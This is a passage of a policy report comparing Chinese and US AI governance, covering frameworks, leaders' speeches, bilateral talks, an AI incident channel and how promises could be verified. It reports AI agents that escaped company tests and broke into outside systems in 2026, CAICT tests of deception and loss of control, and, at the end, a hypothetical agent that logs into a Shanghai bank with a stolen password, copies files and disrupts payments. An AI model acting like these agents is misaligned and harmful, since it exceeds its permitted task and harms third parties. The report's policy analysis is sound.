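The second version also warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" concerning nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The concern is misuse of dangerous knowledge, and the framework's remedy is to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of training data. "Loss of control" in Chinese documents can therefore refer either to this kind of misuse or to losing control of an AI system.

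Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework's main audience was Chinese, not foreign. TC260 released it during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, rather than waiting for the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where China presented a different initiative. Ten days after the release, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks, which would be of little use to foreign diplomats.

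Comments by Chinese experts support this conclusion. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, writing on the CAC's website, described a "major leap" from only preventing risks to keeping AI under human control. China Daily quoted Wang as saying that the framework aimed to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Since these aims include both the Party's usual concerns and human survival, it is hard to claim that "control" meant only one of them.

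The frameworks are still only guidance. The second version lists nearly thirty risks without ranking them, so it cannot show how much loss of control mattered compared with, say, forbidden content or lost jobs.

### A safety institute for foreign visitors?

The diplomatic explanation is strongest for the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit in Paris. Its organisers called it China's version of the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Even its name suits the audience, since the English version puts safety before development and the Chinese version puts development first.

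Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* and found that the association mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it did not seem set up to test advanced models itself, although some of its members run their own tests. They concluded that the government probably supported it chiefly to take part in global discussions.

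The people behind the association had other reasons. They include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Singer and colleagues think the association's leading experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophe and had spent years trying to build an institution that fitted China's politics. A government that backs a body for prestige may later take its experts' advice.

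Singer and colleagues suggested the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July as an early test of the group's influence, based on how seriously leaders discussed the risks and whether concrete commitments followed. Premier Li Qiang told the conference that people should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. This was high-level support, but Zhang had said much the same two years earlier.

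### How much of a priority?

In November 2025 a state think tank published something the frameworks lacked, a ranking of AI risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology works under the industry ministry and helps to set the country's AI standards. Its 58-page report judged risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. Concordia AI summarises the results:

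| Priority | Example | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| High | None given | Severe, likely and already present in current systems |
| Medium | Chatbots leaking data in some industries | Less severe, but likely and based on mature technology |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Extremely severe, but unlikely soon and based on immature technology |
| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage | Limited threat so far |

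The academy therefore put data leaks ahead of losing control of a highly advanced AI system. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for the second danger. It also warned of "alignment resistance", in which a model resists attempts to make it follow human aims.

One objection to the ranking is that a very unlikely disaster can deserve more attention than a common nuisance if it is bad enough, and that waiting for the technology to mature may leave too little time to prepare. The academy could answer that it did recommend preparation, and that officials with limited staff should deal with present harms first. The academy also estimated the likelihood of disaster before the break-ins by American companies' AI agents in the summer of 2026.

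The report weakens the idea that Chinese concern was purely for show, since an organisation trying to impress foreigners would be unlikely to announce that loss of control was a medium-to-low priority. That ranking also suggests that the concern was modest. The academy observed that foreign safety tests focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on compliance with the country's laws, policies and values.

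Official documents also covered misuse unevenly. The academy tested whether open-source coding models would help with cyberattacks but did not discuss nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Three days later, the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control. It called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", but its sections on biological, nuclear and cyber threats did not mention AI. Concordia AI suggests that the office may have wanted to highlight a workshop on chemicals that China had recently co-hosted.

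Experts continued to express more concern about catastrophic risks than leaders did. Also in November, a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report on the risks of AI, including risks to "human survival". The report proposed emergency procedures for halting dangerous experiments. But official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

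### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, before foreign heads of state and the leaders of international organisations (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026). He said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems.

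Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, discussing the speech for DigiChina, called this his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. He had raised a similar alarm in January, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. The word he used in July, *shikong* (失控), is also less flexible than *kekong*.

Analysts disagreed about what the warning meant. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), interprets it as saying that AI could escape human control, and as part of China's long-standing willingness to cooperate. MIRI is an American nonprofit that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, so it has an interest in finding a willing partner in Beijing.

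Arcesati was more cautious. She thought Xi probably meant AI systems going wrong, but she was not sure that China's leaders worried about misalignment as AI safety researchers understand it. His reference to "inherent" as well as "secondary" risks might show concern about flaws in the design of models. But the day before, the Party's main theoretical journal had published an essay that seemed to define human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. Under that definition, people could lose control by relying too much on a perfectly obedient chatbot, because their judgement would suffer.

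Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks on AI or mention it in a list. Xiaomeng Lu linked the change in rhetoric to the progress of Chinese models and argued that Beijing now has more reason to show foreign customers and governments that it shares their worries. Lu could not say whether the change was strategic or opportunistic. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, thought the conference was aimed at developing countries, not Washington.

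Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted more testing of models' abilities before release in China and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. But Xi also reaffirmed his support for open-source AI.

The foreign audience clearly influenced the speech, but Xi had also said similar things to his own officials at the January session, a meeting of Party leaders. According to Lu, Xi also gave AI safety more attention than usual at a national science and technology conference a few days before going to Shanghai. This makes it unlikely that the warning was meant only for foreigners. It is much less clear how much he is prepared to slow Chinese companies because of it.

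### Has a binding rule followed?

Xi had already called for new AI laws, regulations and systems for monitoring risks at a Politburo study session in April 2025, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The amended Cybersecurity Law, passed that October, mentions risk monitoring, but Concordia AI called the change mainly a policy signal in *AI Safety in China #23*.

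The archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* shows that in September 2026, after the Shanghai speech, the CAC drew attention to loss of control and the biological risks of AI, and TC260 published a third version of its framework. Legal experts proposed new draft AI laws in October. By then the CAC, TC260 and Xi had all named loss of control as a risk, which had not been true in 2023. None of these steps gave companies an enforceable duty to look for it.

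China also introduced new export controls on AI in October. Such controls are binding, but they only restrict who can receive a technology. They might keep a model away from foreign criminals without requiring anyone to check whether it obeys its developers. When China was debating the controls in July, Arcesati could not tell whether officials were worried about misalignment or about losing know-how to competitors.

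The mandatory standards on AI agents that TC260 is drafting could change this. Zhou Hui, who led the work on the 2023 model law, wants to go much further. In a late 2025 essay, he argued that a superintelligent system with the wrong aims could threaten human survival. He proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or use of certain high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. This could let the government stop a company from training a dangerous model in private, a power that neither the Interim Measures nor EO 14110 provided. Zhou acknowledged that Chinese lawyers did not yet agree on whether the country needed a comprehensive AI law.

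## What have the two governments agreed with each other?

China and the United States have endorsed statements that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they also agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. None of these texts is a treaty or places a duty on AI companies in either country.

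| Date | Step | Form it took |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI | Joint text of 28 countries and the European Union |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi promise government talks on AI | Separate national accounts |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials hold those talks in Geneva | Separate national accounts |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons | The same point in both national accounts |
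| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to hold talks on AI | Statements by officials on each side |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on a dialogue and an incident channel | Separate written lists of outcomes |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss human control, including of military AI | Chinese account of the meeting; American official's interview |

### The chip controls of October 2023

The United States first imposed a restriction that autumn. Under the existing export controls, from October 2022, a chip needed a licence for sale to China only if it exceeded limits on both its computing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing two powerful chips for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, that exchanged data slowly enough to stay under the second limit.

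On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this gap. It dropped the limit on data exchange and judged chips by their total processing power and their processing power per unit of area. The new rules covered the A800 and H800. They also required licences for sales to dozens of other countries from which chips might reach China, and to foreign branches of companies headquartered in China. Commerce Secretary Raimondo said the aim was to keep China from getting chips that could drive advances in AI with military uses.

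China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed the rules and accused Washington of defining national security too broadly. The next day Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which includes a complaint about countries that obstruct others' AI development.

The dispute has complicated later talks about AI safety. American officials see the controls as a way to keep dangerous technology from a rival's army. Chinese officials see them as an attempt to hold back their economy, which gives them a reason to distrust other American proposals on AI risks.

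### The Bletchley Declaration

EO 14110 left open the possibility of talks with China. Its opening principles said the government would promote AI safety "with other nations, including our competitors". The order did not name China, and its detailed instructions on diplomacy mostly concerned allies and partners.

China and the United States both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It attributed substantial risks to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

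That second phrase describes misalignment more explicitly than anything in either country's own rules from 2023. It is the two governments' earliest joint statement about misalignment, and none of the later bilateral texts describes the problem as clearly.

The declaration was also easy to sign. The British hosts needed wording that 28 countries could accept, so it committed signatories only to study the risks together and develop their own policies, which could differ. It had no deadlines and no way to check compliance. It is non-binding guidance under the four grades of evidence.

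On the second day of the summit, the United States and a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies on plans to test new models before release. At the third summit in the series, held in Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement and the United States refused.

### Biden, Xi and the Geneva talks

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The White House said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety. Neither government announced a pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, which some press reports had predicted. According to the Chinese account, Xi also complained that export controls and sanctions were seriously harming China's legitimate interests.

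The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department represented the United States. A foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side, which also included the CAC, the agency that approves China's chatbots.

The governments issued separate accounts, both describing an exchange of views on the risks of AI. The American account added that the delegation had raised concerns about China's misuse of the technology. The Chinese account added a protest against American restrictions on China's AI industry, and said the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. Neither government reported any agreement on a particular risk.

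They did not hold a second round before Biden left office in January 2025. However, each supported the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations General Assembly in 2024. The American resolution promoted safe and trustworthy AI, while the Chinese one was about helping poorer countries develop and use AI.

### Nuclear weapons

At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments' written accounts of the meeting include these points.

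The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. China's agreement was therefore a change in what it was willing to say, though it may not have changed how China handles its weapons. There is no public sign that either country had planned to let a machine decide whether to launch.

The statement covers the decision to use a weapon but does not mention the systems that inform it, such as software that interprets radar signals. A president who orders a launch because an AI system has mistakenly reported incoming missiles is still in control of the decision. The statement also includes no means of verification, and neither country is likely to let the other inspect its nuclear command system.

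The agreement nevertheless addresses one specific way a catastrophe could happen, which neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Geneva talks had done. It also required little sacrifice from either country, because it did not slow any company's work on AI or affect the balance of military power.

Despite this goodwill, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls on 2 December, 16 days after the Lima meeting. It restricted sales to China of the fast memory used in AI chips and added about 140 companies to a trade blacklist. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use, in response.

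### How the talks resumed under Trump

The Geneva process lapsed after Trump returned to office. aisafetychina, Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January 2026 for official talks on AI to resume. A month later, former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference.

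During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors", such as criminals or terrorists, from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, and spoke of promoting its development and improving its governance (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The spokesperson did not mention a protocol or any particular danger.

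The two sides also gave opposite explanations for the talks. Bessent said that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. Each explanation makes the speaker's own country look stronger, so neither is good evidence of why the other government joined the talks.

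Chips remained a problem. Trump had loosened the controls in December 2025 by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were uncertain how much the new channels for dialogue would achieve and were still watching semiconductors as a main open question.

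### Was the 2026 dialogue the first?

Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry then told reporters that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

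Taken literally, this is wrong, because officials had met in Geneva 28 months earlier for talks devoted to AI. Fudan University describes the Geneva meeting as the "first round" of the dialogue that Biden and Xi had agreed on in San Francisco. Zhao's call for a revival also implies that earlier talks had taken place.

The claim makes sense if "first" refers to the new series. Trump and Xi had agreed on this dialogue in May, and the New York meeting seems to have been its opening session. The agreement they published that week also calls the session planned for November the "next exchange", which implies an earlier one.

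Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks, while the later talks were led by Bessent and He, who were also their countries' main trade negotiators. This gave AI more senior attention than it had received in Geneva. It also placed AI alongside tariffs and farm exports, in negotiations where each side is used to exchanging concessions.

### Two versions of the September agreement

On the morning of his summit with Xi, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). But a few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), it was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could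 threaten humanity.

At first, the summit appeared to have ended with nothing formal on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), specialists at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, said so on 25 September in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*. Late that night the White House published its list of outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day. The table compares the AI items in the two lists, using the American terms reported by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

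| | American list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
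| Terminology | Both sides will call AI "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

The lists differ only in the name they use for AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that "super intelligence" here is just Trump's term for AI. The White House said that both sides had adopted the new term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

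Neither list names a specific risk. "Risks and benefits" could include loss of control, biological weapons, unemployment or political content, so each government can raise whatever it likes. That flexibility probably made the agreement easier to reach, but it also makes the 2026 text vaguer about the danger than the declaration both countries endorsed at Bletchley.

The incident channel is the more practical of the two measures, but its purpose is also unclear. Berkowitz and Stan both point out that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident. The American proposal in New York concerned threats to national security, but neither list includes that condition.

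The break-ins of the summer of 2026 show why the definition matters. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and entered the computers of a Chinese bank, Chinese officials could easily mistake this for an attack by the American government, and a prompt warning from Washington might prevent retaliation. But the company might not know what its agent had done, or might not have told its own government, which the agreement does not require it to do.

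A channel is also useful only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined the call. The September list includes a promise, separate from the channel for AI incidents, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

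American officials quickly moved to limit the dialogue's scope. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)).

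According to Roytburg, Xi's main requests that week included looser chip controls. The day before the summit, Pakistan, a founding member of a new China-led AI organisation, warned at the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

### The meeting in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the talks.

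On 16 November, three days before that meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. The new restrictions also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi proposed that the two countries communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The Chinese account does not record any agreement on AI or any comment by Trump about it.

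Press reports of Trump's position are hard to reconcile. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news site BigGo Finance, reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". Trump may have meant a few precautions that fall short of regulation, but neither government has published a list of them.

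Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, in an interview with the television channel CNBC. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

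These versions differ in scope. An agreement covering any military decision would bar a drone from choosing its own target in a minor skirmish, while one covering only major operations probably would not. "Involved" is weaker than "control", which Biden and Xi had used for nuclear weapons. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets after a few seconds is involved in the decision but may have little control over it.

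Neither government mentioned keeping humans in charge of military AI in a written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither had explained how this would work.

Bessent may still have been accurate. Governments leave things out of official accounts, and China might not want to publicise a limit on its armed forces. Or Xi may have made a general remark about human control that Bessent described in more definite terms. Until China confirms Bessent's account, it counts only as an official's speech, the weakest of the four grades. The 2024 nuclear statement is much better established because both governments put it in writing.

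It is also unclear whether the "next exchange" of the AI dialogue took place in November as planned. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session or the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected ten days earlier. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

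## Could the two systems support a joint agreement on dangerous AI?

The Chinese and American systems could support an agreement between the two governments to warn each other about AI accidents, and perhaps a common list of dangers to test for. They are a poor basis for a joint limit on which models companies may train, because neither government knows about every powerful model in its own country and neither can reliably verify the other's claims.

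The case for a larger agreement rests on three claims. First, both governments have arranged to see models before release, so they could compare test results. Second, China could use its filing system to look for dangerous abilities. Third, both governments fear losing control of AI, which may be reason enough to cooperate.

### Could the two governments compare test results?

Officials can compare results only for models they can test, and in both countries their access is incomplete. Chinese regulators do not see models that companies keep in-house, and American officials can test a model only if its developer agrees. The agent break-ins of summer 2026 happened during companies' own tests, so officials who first see a model shortly before launch could easily miss a similar accident.

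The gap is smaller for the best-known developers. CAISI, the federal testing centre, has agreements with the major American ones, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek offer chatbots to the public. But a company has a good reason to stop cooperating with a voluntary scheme when it gets an alarming result, which is the result the other government would most want to know about.

China also lacks an obvious body to do the testing. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of field reports from the World AI Conference, describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory as perhaps the country's most capable evaluator of advanced models, but reports little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand models from companies before release. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be testing its competitors' models.

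### Do they test for the same dangers?

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in what each country tells its own citizens and companies. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards and company white papers. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English picked out 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or governance method they discussed. Two authors separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, then discussed and resolved any differences between their judgments.

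| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; discrimination; failure in unusual conditions; models that nobody can explain | Evaluations; red-teaming; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
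| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot projects |

The study's overall tone is hopeful, but an agreement on dangerous models would probably need risk assessments and disclosure, and the two systems overlapped only weakly on both.

The "moderate" score for dangerous capabilities also doesn't reflect a difference in what officials test. Documents from both countries mentioned chemical weapons. But the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state think tank that ranked AI risks in 2025, had classified hazardous chemicals under content security, alongside gambling and pornography. Under EO 14110, the question was how much AI would add to what a person could already do with the internet.

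These approaches can give opposite results for the same model. Suppose a chatbot refuses every question about chemical weapons, but a skilled user can remove its safeguards and get expert help. It would do well on a test of forbidden content, but a test of how much it could help someone make a weapon would show that it was dangerous. Officials who exchanged only the scores might each think the other side had made a mistake.

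The study is also weak evidence of what the governments want now. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from EO 14110, which has since been revoked. Only 82 of the 241 Chinese passages came from Party or state bodies. Most of the rest came from companies, and some came from scholars' draft laws that the government has never adopted. Part of the Chinese evidence on weapons and malware was the sentence on long-term risks that TC260 later dropped.

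Chinese researchers have since moved closer to the American kind of test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports tests of hacking, persuasion and deception, including 17 complex new hacking scenarios. It found that deception was highly sensitive to bad data, and that contamination of 1 to 5 percent was enough to affect it.

There is also some official interest in comparing such tests. In March 2026, Zhou Bowen, the Shanghai laboratory's director, called for work on international recognition of each country's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. He was speaking as chair of TC260's new working group on AI safety. The two countries could start modestly by testing the same downloadable model, since neither would need the other's permission. However, most of the leading downloadable models are Chinese, so the tests would reveal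 much less about American models than about Chinese ones.

### Could China's filing system look for dangerous abilities?

In principle, Chinese regulators could add tests for deception or weapons knowledge to the filing process for large models. Bit Wise suggested in 2024 that a filing system that worked like a licence could become a strong tool for governing the risks of future models.

China now has an official framework for some of these tests. On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which adds a category called frontier safety. This category covers models' self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The tests CAICT published in 2025 were much narrower and dealt mainly with false statements and the security of coding models.

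CAICT has not yet put most of this into practice. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of the benchmark, and its first results of the year were about AI agents on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. According to AI Safety in China, it was unclear when CAICT would test for the full range of frontier risks.

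No public rule makes a filing depend on CAICT's results. AGORA's text of TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, directs companies to follow the document's own assessment procedure when they file. The 2025 national standard, which also supports filing, predates the new benchmark. The CAC, which runs the filing system, might consult CAICT informally, but there is no evidence that it does.

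CAICT's tests are also voluntary. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that companies register to take part and receive certificates afterwards. In July 2025 CAICT tested 15 coding models from three Chinese companies and rated two as high risk and nine as medium risk, but it has kept most of its results anonymous. ChinAI also cites the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who says that Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming of advanced models and that the system depends mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government in time.

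CAICT's benchmark is most likely to become a binding test through TC260. One of the vice-chairs of Zhou's working group comes from CAICT, so CAICT now helps write the standards that companies follow when they file, as well as designing frontier tests. The group could add a pass mark for deception, much as TC260-003 set one for unacceptable answers. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety and guardrails but don't name deception or loss of control.

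Companies would probably comply. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of following government rules and seldom as a research priority. They are therefore unlikely to run such tests unprompted, but one new requirement from the CAC could change what they all do.

Some Americans would object to any agreement that relied on this system. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, argues that China uses its AI rules for political control and hides this abroad by leaving "AI safety" undefined. Even with that motive, the CAC could use the same power against a model that helps terrorists. But American officials could not tell from a completed filing whether anyone had checked for that danger. An agreement would therefore have to name particular tests, since recognising Chinese filings as a whole would also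 mean endorsing the political tests.

### Is a shared fear of losing control enough?

Scientists from the two countries have agreed on the danger more clearly than their governments have. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a joint statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The scientists wrote that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and mentioned both misuse and loss of control.

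It is less certain that officials share this fear. After the Shanghai conference, Graylin thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support in China because regulators there cared mainly about information. Triolo attended the same conference and called Xi's remarks on AI safety groundbreaking. They were partly describing different people, since Graylin drew on developers and contacts close to regulators, while Triolo was writing about Xi and the country's safety researchers. On the American side, EO 14409 covers only hacking.

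Both governments are more clearly worried about criminals and terrorists using AI. Graylin thought proposals on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons had a better chance, and Bessent's first proposal in May 2026 was also about such groups. The two governments could start with these threats without agreeing on how likely a machine is to escape human control.

Rivalry between the United States and China makes it harder for them to act together even on a fear they share, but enemies have cooperated before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, because an accidental Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on avoiding incidents at sea, although both expected to remain adversaries.

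But the nuclear devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. AI safety research is often harder to separate from work that makes models better. For example, developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers to make it safer, and the same training makes it more useful. A government that shared its best safety methods could help a competitor build better models.

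Distrust is another obstacle. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) quotes a participant in a long-running dialogue on AI and national security, who said the talks took place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Chinese contacts told Graylin they doubted the United States would honour an agreement. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said Washington must first prove that American AI companies follow the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.

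*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls. Leaving them out would protect the talks from the two countries' most bitter dispute, but it would be hard for China to accept, because several Chinese developers told Graylin that chip controls make AI less safe by leaving less computing power for tests. The developers have a commercial reason to say so, but testing does compete with training for the same chips.

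### Checking a promise without helping a rival

If the two governments promised to tell each other before any company trained a model above a certain size, each would need a way to check that the other was keeping its promise.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification from evaluation. An evaluator tries to find out what a model can do, while a verifier only checks a stated claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, so verification reveals less. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

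Methods for checking compliance with an AI agreement are still immature. Inspectors who count chips in a data centre might also learn how it is protected. If the two countries built a checking device together, one could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

Verifying how a model will behave is much harder than verifying how much computing power was used. Mathematical methods can prove that some software meets its specification, but they are inadequate for language models and for complex agents that deal with people. The easiest promises to check would therefore be about computing power, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

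Comparing test results has a different drawback, which is that it can help a rival improve its own models. To find a model's full ability, testers look for the instructions that bring out its best performance. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their products. A tester who shared a similar trick for hacking tasks would give a rival a better hacking tool. Scores can also help a rival by giving its developers a target.

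Bucknall and colleagues conclude that cooperating on verification and shared protocols is less risky than cooperating on evaluations or shared infrastructure. The study of policy documents, of which Siddiqui was also a lead author, recommended that the governments discuss testing for dangers to national security. Officials could follow both papers by agreeing that no company should release a model that helps an untrained person make a biological weapon, while keeping their test questions and scores private.

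### What would an incident report have to contain?

A common definition of an AI incident is the most urgent of the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues suggest, because the two governments have already agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents.

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh propose defining an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or compromised, endangering life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They would limit incident notices to technical facts and leave out accusations and intelligence.

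In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing an AI agent on a simulated network, but a configuration error connects it to the internet. The agent logs into a server at a bank in Shanghai with a stolen password, copies some files and disrupts the bank's payment service for 40 minutes. The table shows what Washington would have to tell Beijing for both governments to recognise the same event.

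| Item | What the notice would say | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Time and location | The agent was active from 02:10 to 05:40 GMT; these are the internet addresses it used and reached | The bank can find the event in its own records |
| System | The developer, the model and its version, and how many copies were running | Other copies may behave the same way |
| Behaviour | It logged in without permission and copied files | Both sides can accept this description, whatever they think caused it |
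| Instructions | The company's records show a test task and no order to enter outside systems | It helps to distinguish an accident from an attack |
| Harm | It copied files and disrupted payments for 40 minutes | Officials can judge how serious the event is |
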